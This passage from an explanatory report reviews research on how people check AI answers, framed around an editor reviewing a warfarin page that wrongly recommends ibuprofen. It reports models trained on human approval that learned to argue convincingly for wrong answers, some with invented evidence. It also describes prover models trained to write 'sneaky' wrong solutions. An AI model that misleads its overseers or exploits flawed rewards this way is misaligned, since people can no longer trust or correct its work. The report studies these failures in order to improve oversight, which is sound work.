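This weakens the argument somewhat. If a system learns to write vague, jargon-filled answers because a reward model scores them highly, people can still see that the answers are bad. Features that appeal to both people and reward models are more dangerous. Lists are one example, since both mostly preferred them, and the ibuprofen advice is in a tidy list.

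*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model could develop a significant bias towards a format when less than 1% of its training data was biased. Using AI judges instead of people doesn't avoid the problem. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges put style above factual accuracy and safety.

Developers can correct for some of this. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was the worse one. This reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% of cases to 32.5%. Disagreement fell mainly for vagueness and jargon, and rose slightly for structure and flattery.

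Public rankings of AI systems use statistics to correct for features, such as length and formatting, that affect votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024) estimated the effect of these two features and removed it, which changed the ranking. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Chatbot Arena later added an adjustment for positive or negative tone, but warned that tone might be linked to the quality of an answer.

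These corrections make a ranking fairer to systems that write short answers. They don't help anyone find a factual error, and they wouldn't affect a short, plain answer recommending ibuprofen.

### Wrong answers that more people accepted

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a language model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. The model answered two-option questions about passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choices. The researchers trained it with either a general reward model, based on people's votes on all kinds of answers, or a task-specific one, based on judgments of arguments about such passages.

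They then had 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, far too little time to read it all. A correct judgment earned them twice as much as a mistaken one.

| Measure | General, before | General, after | Task-specific, before | Task-specific, after |
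|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong answers accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| mistaken judgments overall | 40.8% | 48.2% | 42.9% | 58.5% |

Approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points, although the answers were barely more accurate. The first row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented.

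In a similar experiment with computer programs, ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the AI wrote before it was trained on human approval, and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward.

When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the model became more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. They concluded that flawed rewards had led the model to exploit people's weaknesses, and that this could happen in ordinary training.

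### The bugs in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenged that conclusion after finding major bugs in the original code. The reward models never received the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but couldn't check it. The language model received only the start of each passage during training, and by an AI model's estimate, 86–88% of these extracts didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming experiment, the code had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

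Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information by design, because real evaluators can't read everything either. An appendix to their paper lists the inputs to the reward models and the language model, and the passage is missing from both. A reader could easily miss the difference between these two omissions. Withholding the passage from a reward model might imitate a hurried evaluator, but that doesn't explain why the language model should have to answer without it.

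Chandna and colleagues then corrected only the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. The new model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. Higher rewards now accompanied more correct answers, so they found no support for the original claim.

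They also tried the newer model with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed near chance, which confirms that the missing text mattered a great deal. When they repeated the original training, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but with the newer model it didn't. The older model, or the way it answered, may explain part of the original result.

Chandna and colleagues showed that a corrected system gets more answers right. They had no human evaluators, so they didn't show whether people would catch the errors it still makes. They also didn't rerun the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programs. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid raters.

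The human measurements are valid despite the critique, because the bugs affected only the training. People did accept many more wrong answers from the trained model. The study is therefore good evidence that training with a reward that doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones can produce errors that motivated readers miss when they are in a hurry, but poor evidence that standard training does this. Its figures aren't a sound basis for estimating how often people miss current systems' errors.

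A reward model without the passage is much like the editor, who would be rating advice on ibuprofen without knowing how the drug affects bleeding. Developers who relied on ratings from people like the editor could therefore recreate the flaw even with bug-free code. They can reduce the risk by hiring specialists as raters or, where possible, by rewarding results that a computer can check.

### Training answers to be checkable

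Rewarding only correct results can also make a model's answers harder for an overseer to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for getting the right final answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

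To address this, the researchers trained for answers that are easy to check. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, learns from an answer key to predict which are right. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They reward it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it is helpful and with wrong ones when it is sneaky. The verifier then trains again on data that includes the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. As the verifier learns from the sneaky solutions which shortcuts fail, the prover gets less reward for solutions that only look right.

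Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. People became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same model writes both kinds of solution, depending on its instructions, so the method also produces a model that can write subtle errors on request.

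Checkable solutions were correct less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy, a drop in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put accuracy at 60% for the checkable solutions and 80% for the others, and tried to remove the difference by using two models. One model solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. The training penalizes convincing rewrites of wrong solutions.

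In their test, the solver answered 57.0% of problems correctly and the rewritten solutions were correct for 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. They also suggest the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

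School mathematics suits this method because the researchers have an answer key and readers can check each step themselves. The editor couldn't check the ibuprofen advice that way, no matter how clearly the page explained it.

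## Exercises that make readers test their understanding

The editor can't retrain the AI system but can change how they read its answers. Psychologists have tested exercises in which readers recall a text, explain it to themselves, or commit to an answer before seeing someone else's. Most of the experiments measure how well readers judge their own understanding or how much they learn, and only a few measure whether people reject wrong answers.

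### Writing keywords after a delay

In *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* (Thiede, Anderson and Therriault, 2003), 66 students read six encyclopedia texts of roughly 1,100 to 1,600 words each. One group read all six, then saw each title again and wrote five keywords that captured the essence of that text. For a text on the Titanic, a student might write "iceberg" and "shipwreck". A second group wrote keywords right after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All students then rated how well they had understood each text and took a test on it.

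Engelen, Camp and colleagues (2018), in *Teachers’ monitoring of students’ text comprehension*, give an average gamma of 0.27 without keywords and 0.70 with delayed keywords. This means that, excluding ties, students ranked about 64% of text pairs correctly without keywords and about 85% with delayed keywords. Students who wrote keywords immediately were much less accurate than those who wrote them after a delay.

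Writing keywords after a delay didn't improve scores on the first test. The students then chose which texts to reread and took a second, longer test on all six.

| Group | First test, texts chosen for rereading | First test, other texts | Second test, texts chosen for rereading | Second test, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delayed keywords | 27% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| immediate keywords | 43% | 49% | 51% | 46% |
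| no keywords | 44% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

All three groups reread two or three texts on average, but the delayed-keyword group chose the ones they had understood worst. Some of their improvement on those texts is to be expected, because very low scores tend to rise on a second test. But they also did better overall, scoring about 68% on the second test, compared with 52% and 56% for the other groups. The keywords helped them recognize which texts they had understood poorly, and rereading those texts improved their comprehension.

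Delayed summaries have a similar effect. According to Engelen and colleagues, gamma rose from 0.28 to 0.60 in Thiede and Anderson's *Summarizing can improve metacomprehension accuracy*, and from 0.21 to 0.64 in Anderson and Thiede's *Why Do Delayed Summaries Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy?* (2008).

### Why the delay matters

Just after finishing a text, readers still remember many of its details, so they can write keywords even if they haven't understood it well. After reading several other texts, they have forgotten most of them and have to rely on their situation model. If they then struggle to think of keywords, they probably didn't understand the text. Anderson and Thiede found that people who wrote summaries after a delay judged their understanding more by the gist and less by details than people who wrote them immediately.

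In *Understanding the Delayed-Keyword Effect on Metacomprehension Accuracy*, Thiede, Dunlosky and colleagues (2005) found that readers have to produce something, as well as wait, to judge their understanding of a text more accurately. Thinking about the text after a delay, or reading a list of keywords, didn't help.

In *Delayed Metacomprehension Judgments Do Not Directly Improve Learning from Texts*, Hausman and Kubik (2023) tested whether people learn more just by judging their understanding after a delay. Their 210 participants read a text about minerals in five short sections. Some then rated how well they understood 12 of its ideas. Others silently recalled each section, did both, or did neither. A week later, those who had only rated their understanding did not score reliably higher than those who had done neither (a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range from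 −0.19 to 0.53). Silent recall made no reliable difference either.

The ratings also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation (gamma) between ratings and correct answers was 0.16 for people who only made ratings and 0.21 for those who recalled each section first. People spent about 20 seconds recalling a section and may have stopped once it felt familiar. A review form that asks "How well did you understand this page?" is therefore unlikely to help the editor much.

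Hausman and Kubik's participants judged ideas within one text, which is closer to the editor's task than ranking six texts. Another experiment that measured accuracy within single texts found no benefit from writing summaries after a delay. Writing keywords after a delay may help the editor choose which of several pages to reread, but there is little reason to expect it to help them choose a particular paragraph.

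### Smaller effects in later research

A 2020 meta-analysis combined 28 results from 2,236 people who had used delayed keywords, summaries, rereading or similar exercises. On average, the exercises made people better at ranking texts by how well they had understood them, with a gain of 0.46 standard deviations. The gain in the original keyword experiment, from 0.27 to 0.70, works out at about 0.84 standard deviations, nearly twice the average. The exercises also improved comprehension slightly.

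In an experiment with 108 students in Germany, writing keywords after a delay improved the students' rankings but didn't reduce their average overestimate. Comparing their keywords with an expert's improved the rankings further but made the students underconfident. The editor has no expert's keywords to compare with, and if an expert were available, it would be better to ask them about the ibuprofen.

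Children benefit less reliably. Engelen and colleagues found that writing keywords or summaries did not improve accuracy among 255 Dutch sixth-graders, whose gamma averaged only 0.10. In *Elementary School Experience with Comprehension Testing May Influence Metacomprehension Accuracy* (Thiede, Redford and colleagues, 2012), American seventh- and eighth-graders at a school that emphasized reading for meaning wrote keywords some time after reading. Long-time students then judged their understanding more accurately than newcomers did. Perhaps the newcomers expected questions about details and judged themselves by what they could remember, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

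Adults can change their expectations more quickly. The meta-analysis found that one of the most promising exercises was telling readers that a test would require inferences and showing them sample questions. The editor could likewise practice with questions such as "Which patients should not follow this advice?"

In a recent study by Xu and colleagues, however, 70 Chinese university students judged their understanding more accurately without a delay. Trying to predict a text's content before reading it made their judgments worse, probably because they knew too little about the subject. The editor would have the same difficulty with warfarin.

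### Explaining a text to oneself

In self-explanation, readers stop regularly to explain to themselves what a passage means and how it follows from what came before. In 2018 Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons covering about 5,900 learners and found that prompts to self-explain improved learning by about 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner who received prompts did better than about 71% of those who didn't.

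In 2014, Mark Hodds, Lara Alcock and Matthew Inglis gave students a short booklet that taught them to explain each line of a mathematical proof using earlier lines or things they already knew, instead of just rewording it. The students then read a proof and scored nearly one standard deviation higher on questions about it than students without the training. In a second experiment, trained students moved their eyes between lines more often, as mathematicians do. The training also worked in an ordinary lecture, where the gain was smaller but still present about three weeks later.

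These results show better comprehension. Self-explanation is less dependable as a way to improve self-knowledge, and was the only exercise in the 2020 meta-analysis without a reliable effect on how well people ranked texts. (Trying to explain a device can reveal gaps in what someone knows about it, but that is a different task from ranking texts.)

There seems to be no direct evidence that self-explanation training helps readers reject invalid arguments. Hodds and colleagues tested how well students understood correct proofs. The training could plausibly help with faulty ones too, because a reader who has to justify every line may find one that nothing supports.

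But explaining a false claim could also make it more convincing. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a patient's case history and asked them to explain why an event might have happened later in the patient's life. People then thought the event was more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. The editor might explain the ibuprofen line by saying that food protects the stomach, which sounds sensible but ignores how the drug affects bleeding. After giving this reason, the editor might trust the advice more.

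### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think at the moment of decision. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

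Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing methods: they decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The three methods gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
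| correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| followed the AI when it was wrong | — | 64% | 48% |
| correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people reject wrong suggestions, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It didn't reliably improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. That loss may be acceptable if following wrong suggestions is especially harmful.

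The benefit depended partly on how much people enjoyed demanding thought. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, but this difference was not reliable. Both groups became better at identifying the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoyed demanding thought more became reliably better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

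People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but on average didn't like them significantly less. People who enjoyed demanding thought did like them significantly less (3.44 compared with 3.75), although they seemed to benefit most from them. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with the designs they trusted and liked less.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Training doctors to use similar strategies has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after learning about biases and how to counter them, and another in which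 training in cognitive forcing didn't reduce medical students' errors.

In the meal experiment, the AI's mistakes came from overlooking a high-carbohydrate food in the photo that about half of the people without AI spotted. Forcing probably helped by giving people a chance to use what they already knew. But if the editor had to write their own advice for an aching joint first, they might well write "ibuprofen". The AI's answer would then seem to confirm theirs and make them more confident in a dangerous mistake.

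### Looking for assumptions in an AI system's plan

Cognitive forcing can also come after people have seen an AI system's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's step-by-step plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

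Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". All four groups then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers checked for mentions of the planted errors.

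People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who considered what might go wrong, but neither group differed reliably from people who did no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The basic comparisons support this only when it is compared with considering what might go wrong. Participants thought that considering what might go wrong was the more helpful exercise.

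The researchers also used a statistical model to adjust for differences between people and tasks. It ranks the groups in the opposite order from the raw results, with the people who looked for assumptions as the least accurate. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show lower accuracy. The model may have mistakenly counted wrong answers as right. If so, the corrected result would favor looking for assumptions over doing no exercise. Until someone checks the analysis, the experiment is only weak evidence that the exercise helps people catch errors.

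### Rereading, warnings and payment

Rereading improved people's judgments of their understanding in the 2020 meta-analysis, although some studies found no benefit. In one experiment, it mainly helped people with weaker reading skills or working memory, perhaps because they were too busy following the text the first time to monitor their understanding. A second reading also gives the editor another chance to see a line they skipped. But many students in Glenberg and colleagues' experiment missed contradictions even though they could reread, and repetition can make a false claim seem truer.

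A general warning to be careful doesn't give people a specific step to take. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people evaluate studies of the death penalty. People asked to be as fair as possible still favored studies that supported their own views. The bias was smaller among others who were asked to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result.

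The editor could try something similar by asking, "Would I also have approved this line if it told patients *not* to take ibuprofen?" The answer is probably yes, since drug warnings are common. An editor who would approve either version doesn't know which is right and needs to ask someone. Nobody seems to have tested this version of the exercise on AI answers, and it would also flag many correct lines.

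Paying people for accuracy can make them try harder, but the extra effort doesn't always improve their answers much. In 2023 Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi and offered some of them more than a month's income for good answers. These students took about 40% longer than students who weren't paid for accuracy, but did only slightly better or no better. Payment combined with feedback did help Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong answers, but their puzzles contained everything needed to find the right one. The warfarin page doesn't, though a bonus might get the editor to read all of it.

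### A reading protocol for the warfarin page

The editor could combine several of these exercises.

1. Before opening the page, spend two minutes writing down what a patient on warfarin should do about a missed tablet, a blow to the head and an aching joint.
2. Read every line at normal speed, which takes about eight and a half minutes.
3. Work on something else for a while, then write five keywords from memory and reread whatever was hard to recall.
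4. For each instruction, write down what must be true for it to be safe, and ask whether the opposite instruction would have seemed just as reasonable.
5. List everything that remains unsettled, and hold the page back until someone has answered it.

If the page contains 20 instructions and each takes half a minute to examine, the protocol takes about 25 minutes, not counting the break, the rereading and the wait for answers. Nobody has tested this combination. The table shows how it might help with the three kinds of error described earlier.

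| Exercise | The page gives two different times for the tablet | The page says a hard blow to the head needs no attention | The page recommends ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing advice first | little help | likely to help, because the editor would probably write "see a doctor" | could backfire if the editor writes "ibuprofen" |
| delayed keywords | might help if the editor tries to recall when to take the tablet | little help | little help, because the line is easy to understand and remember |
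| examining each instruction | likely to help if the editor compares the two passages | likely to help | helps only if the editor thinks to ask about bleeding or realizes they can't rule out the opposite advice |

With the invented figures for an error that takes specialist knowledge, the editor's chance of a sound objection to the ibuprofen line was 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03. Reading every line raises the first number to 1:

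1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

If examining each instruction also raised the chance of noticing a problem from 0.1 to 0.3, the result would be

1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

or about one in seven. That would be five times better than before, but the editor would still miss the error 85% of the time. The 0.3 is also optimistic, because an editor who assumes that the only risk is an upset stomach will see that the page says to take ibuprofen with food and consider the matter settled.

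The wording of the list in step 5 therefore matters. If the editor writes "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?", a pharmacist can answer in seconds without reading the page. If the editor writes "Does food protect the stomach?", the pharmacist may answer it and never learn that the page recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin.

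## Checks outside the answer and aids supplied with it

Rereading the page won't answer the editor's written question, "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" The editor needs another source, but doesn't know enough pharmacology to judge its answer directly. People with a limited understanding of a subject often have to decide whom to believe because they can't judge for themselves what is true.

### Judging the source instead of the claim

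In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. All five kinds of evidence change when the source is an AI system.

An expert who answers objections quickly and smoothly may have thought about them before. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. A language model answers almost any objection smoothly, whether or not it is right.

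A pharmacist's license shows that other pharmacists have found the holder competent. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its score on medical exams or benchmarks. That score measures the system's average performance, possibly that of an earlier version, and doesn't show whether a particular statement about ibuprofen is correct.

Bias is easier to look for in people than in AI answers. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An editor can look up who funded a trial, but an AI answer may combine many sources without naming them, which hides any biases they had.

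Agreement is only useful if the sources make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

and a second system with the same record and entirely separate mistakes would multiply them by 3 again, making 9. But two systems that learned from many of the same web pages will share some mistakes. If the second endorses 95% of the true claims that the first endorsed, and 80% of the false ones, the total is only

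3 × (0.95 / 0.8) ≈ 3.6

Goldman shows that a second source's agreement adds nothing if that source is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when it is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. The editor's practical problem is that nobody can easily say how often two AI systems share a mistake.

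Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't judge a prediction of an eclipse in 2130 when it is made, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether it was correct. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right probably knows the subject.

The editor could build a similar record by sending a pharmacist 100 randomly chosen instructions from the AI system's earlier pages. If the pharmacist found no errors, the editor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such instructions were wrong. That sounds reassuring, but at a 3% error rate, a page with 20 instructions has at least one error

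1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

or nearly half the time, assuming that errors are independent. A good record helps the editor decide how much checking a system needs, but not which line to check.

### Lateral reading

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants judged information about bullying from the largest professional organization of pediatricians and from a small pediatricians' advocacy group that calls homosexuality a harmful choice. According to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), the fact-checkers easily identified the small group's position. Most of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and the students overwhelmingly judged the advocacy group's site more reliable.

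The historians and students mostly stayed on a site and judged it by features such as its logo, its scholarly references or a nonprofit web address. The fact-checkers looked at the site briefly, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organization behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. The fact-checkers also looked through the search results before choosing one, while the historians and students often clicked the first one.

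Fact-checkers do this for a living, so the comparison doesn't show whether other people can learn it. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested that in high schools (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2021), comparing 271 students who had six lessons on fact-checkers' methods with 228 in ordinary classes. Andrews reports that students who took the lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, but still earned only half of the possible points (*It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, 2022).

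A college version of the lessons took 150 minutes. The Conversation's *College students are bombarded by misinformation, so this professor taught them fact-checking* reports that the scores of 3,488 students rose by 18% over a semester. The former leader of the group that developed the lessons wrote the article, which mentions no comparison group. Some of the rise could therefore come from the rest of the course or from practice with the test.

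Readers who leave a page to check it elsewhere can still misjudge it. *Measuring what matters* analyzes 109 responses from one teacher's students, who were asked to judge a climate website backed by the fossil fuel industry. Before the lessons, 7% of the responses showed an attempt at lateral reading, compared with 61% afterwards. Yet some students who found that Exxon Mobil had funded the site took this as a sign that it was credible. An editor could likewise find a relevant warning in a drug leaflet and not realize how serious it was.

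People's reports of their own habits may not help much either. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, students said before the course that they checked sources between "sometimes" and "often". The average answer rose from 3.36 to 3.54 out of 5 among students who had the lessons, and from 3.22 to 3.28 among those who didn't. A charity that wants to know whether its editors check sources would probably learn more by looking at their browser tabs than by asking them.

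Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of training in assessing sources. The table shows the average gain in standard deviations.

| What the researchers averaged | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| all training | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| lateral reading only | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| all training, effect on how people searched | 0.51 | 0.33 to 0.68 |
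| all training, effect on judgments of credibility | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.40 |

The average gain from lateral reading is about as large as the gain in learning that self-explanation prompts produce. But results for lateral reading varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a moderate loss (−0.34) to a very large gain (1.44).

Training improved people's searching more than their verdicts, and an overseer needs good verdicts. Fendt and colleagues think publication bias is unlikely, but one of their tests estimates that only 16% of all results obtained should have been statistically significant, whereas 51% of the reported ones were. A gap like this usually means that some disappointing results were not published.

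Lateral reading also needs some adjustment for AI answers. A search can reveal that an oil company is behind a website, but for an AI answer it reveals only the system's developer. The editor can still use the method on sources the AI cites and on pages they find themselves.

### When searching makes a false claim more convincing

Searching online for a claim, rather than its source, can mislead people. In 2024 Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported five experiments in which people judged whether news articles were true. Searching online made people more likely to believe false articles, by about 19% in the first experiment. In another experiment, which used a browser extension to record what people found, the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites. People were more likely to get such sites when they searched for the article's own headline or web address.

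The wording of a false story appears mostly on pages that repeat it. Reliable pages may use other words, or may not exist yet if the story is new. Someone who pastes the headline into a search engine therefore finds several sites that seem to confirm it.

An editor who searched only for ibuprofen and joint pain would find pages that are accurate but written for people who don't take warfarin. Adding "warfarin" to the query would bring up the warning about taking the two drugs together.

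Searching helps most when reliable pages about the question already exist and the query doesn't assume the answer. It also helps to choose pages by publisher before reading them. Effort alone isn't enough, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers gained nothing overall from researching each question for 20 minutes, with or without AI-written guidance. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, and an editor who reads only that summary has only consulted another AI system, which may have made the same mistake.

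### Three aids compared

Developers can save the overseer a search by supplying evidence with the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of supplying evidence with 162 people. Each person judged 15 AI answers to questions about popular articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta.

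One group could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The third saw an explanation from an AI model. The researchers described the model as a different AI checking the answer, but they had prompted it to justify the answer. Even so, its explanations sometimes disputed wrong answers.

| Measure | Full article | Matching paragraphs | AI explanation |
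|---|---|---|---|
| time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The two estimates follow from the rows above them. Right answers that people accept count towards both the share accepted and the share judged correctly, so they cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. If people accept a share *f* of the wrong answers, which make up 30% of the total, then

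accepted − correct = 0.3*f* − 0.3(1 − *f*) = 0.3(2*f* − 1)

With AI explanations, the difference is 0.865 − 0.808 = 0.057, which gives an *f* of about 0.60.

Overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the groups, so a developer who measured only that would have chosen the AI explanation because it was the fastest aid. But people who saw the explanation were significantly worse at recognizing wrong answers, and they were about as confident as everyone else, averaging 4.2 out of 5.

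False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If the same rates held for a system that was wrong 5% of the time, people with AI explanations would accept 30 of the 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 and reject 18 right ones. People with matching paragraphs would accept only 10 wrong answers but reject 151 right ones. People would judge 95% of the answers correctly with the AI explanations and 84% with the paragraphs. The paragraphs would still be better for the charity if a pharmacist could check every answer the editor rejected.

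Irons and colleagues explain the difference using earlier research on automation, which found that tools that gather information tend to help people, while tools that also recommend a decision make people worse at noticing errors. Participants who saw the AI explanations didn't trust them any more than the other groups trusted their paragraphs or articles, but they had more trust in the AI that produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 and 4.1 in the other groups).

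The aids made little difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a location. For more complicated answers (lists and summaries), people were less accurate with the AI explanation than with the full article. They might have done better if the researchers had asked the AI to assess the answer fairly, and professionals might have been more skeptical than these online workers.

Matching paragraphs would help the editor less than they helped these participants, who always had an article containing the truth. A tool that searches for words such as "ibuprofen", "food" and "joint" would probably retrieve ordinary advice about ibuprofen. A link to a source has the same weakness, because the source may be real and may contain exactly what the AI claims, but about different patients.

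### Marking the doubtful parts

Highlighting can direct an overseer's attention to particular words. In 2023 Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare products using a language model that sometimes gave wrong information. Participants caught substantially more of its errors when colors marked the parts where the model's confidence was lower.

The benefit depends on what the colors represent. In another 2023 study, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions from an AI system. Highlighting the words to which the model had given the lowest probability didn't help more than leaving the code unmarked. Highlighting the parts that a programmer would probably need to edit made people faster and their edits more targeted. Word probability doesn't reliably show which parts of an answer are dangerous, because a model can give a high probability to a dangerous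 recommendation and split its probability between two harmless words.

A checking tool can also give a verdict on each claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a method called FActScore, which splits a text into small facts and compares each one with a knowledge source. Suppose the warfarin page contains 100 claims, one of them wrong, and a tool flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones. On average it would produce

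1 × 0.8 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.75

flags, nearly five of them false alarms. That is still a large improvement for the editor, who has six claims to look up instead of 100. If the editor can settle a flagged claim half the time, as in the earlier figures, the chance of a sound objection rises from 0.03 to 0.40.

Those figures hold only if the tool can detect the error. It might split the ibuprofen line into "ibuprofen can relieve an aching joint" and "people should take ibuprofen with food". Both claims are reasonable on their own, but the danger comes from warfarin, which neither mentions. To catch the problem, the tool would have to use the patient's situation to check every claim.

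People have a similar difficulty when an argument is split up. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they varied widely in how they judged the steps, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

### AI-written criticism

An AI system can write a critique that points to a specific flaw instead of giving a verdict. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested such critiques in 2022 with summaries of short texts. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without them.

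In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code, partly on programs where people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so a person with the right skills can filter out some of the model's mistakes.

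The programmers could check whether a criticism was fair by running the code or working through it. The editor couldn't tell a correct warning about ibuprofen from an invented one about vitamin C, but a specific warning would at least give the editor a question for the pharmacist. Asking one unnecessary question takes little time, though asking fifty would take much more.

Zhang and colleagues tried a back-and-forth version without people. One AI model defended an answer to a difficult science question, and another challenged it. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. When the researchers told the defender to argue for a wrong answer, the challenger rejected most of its defenses.

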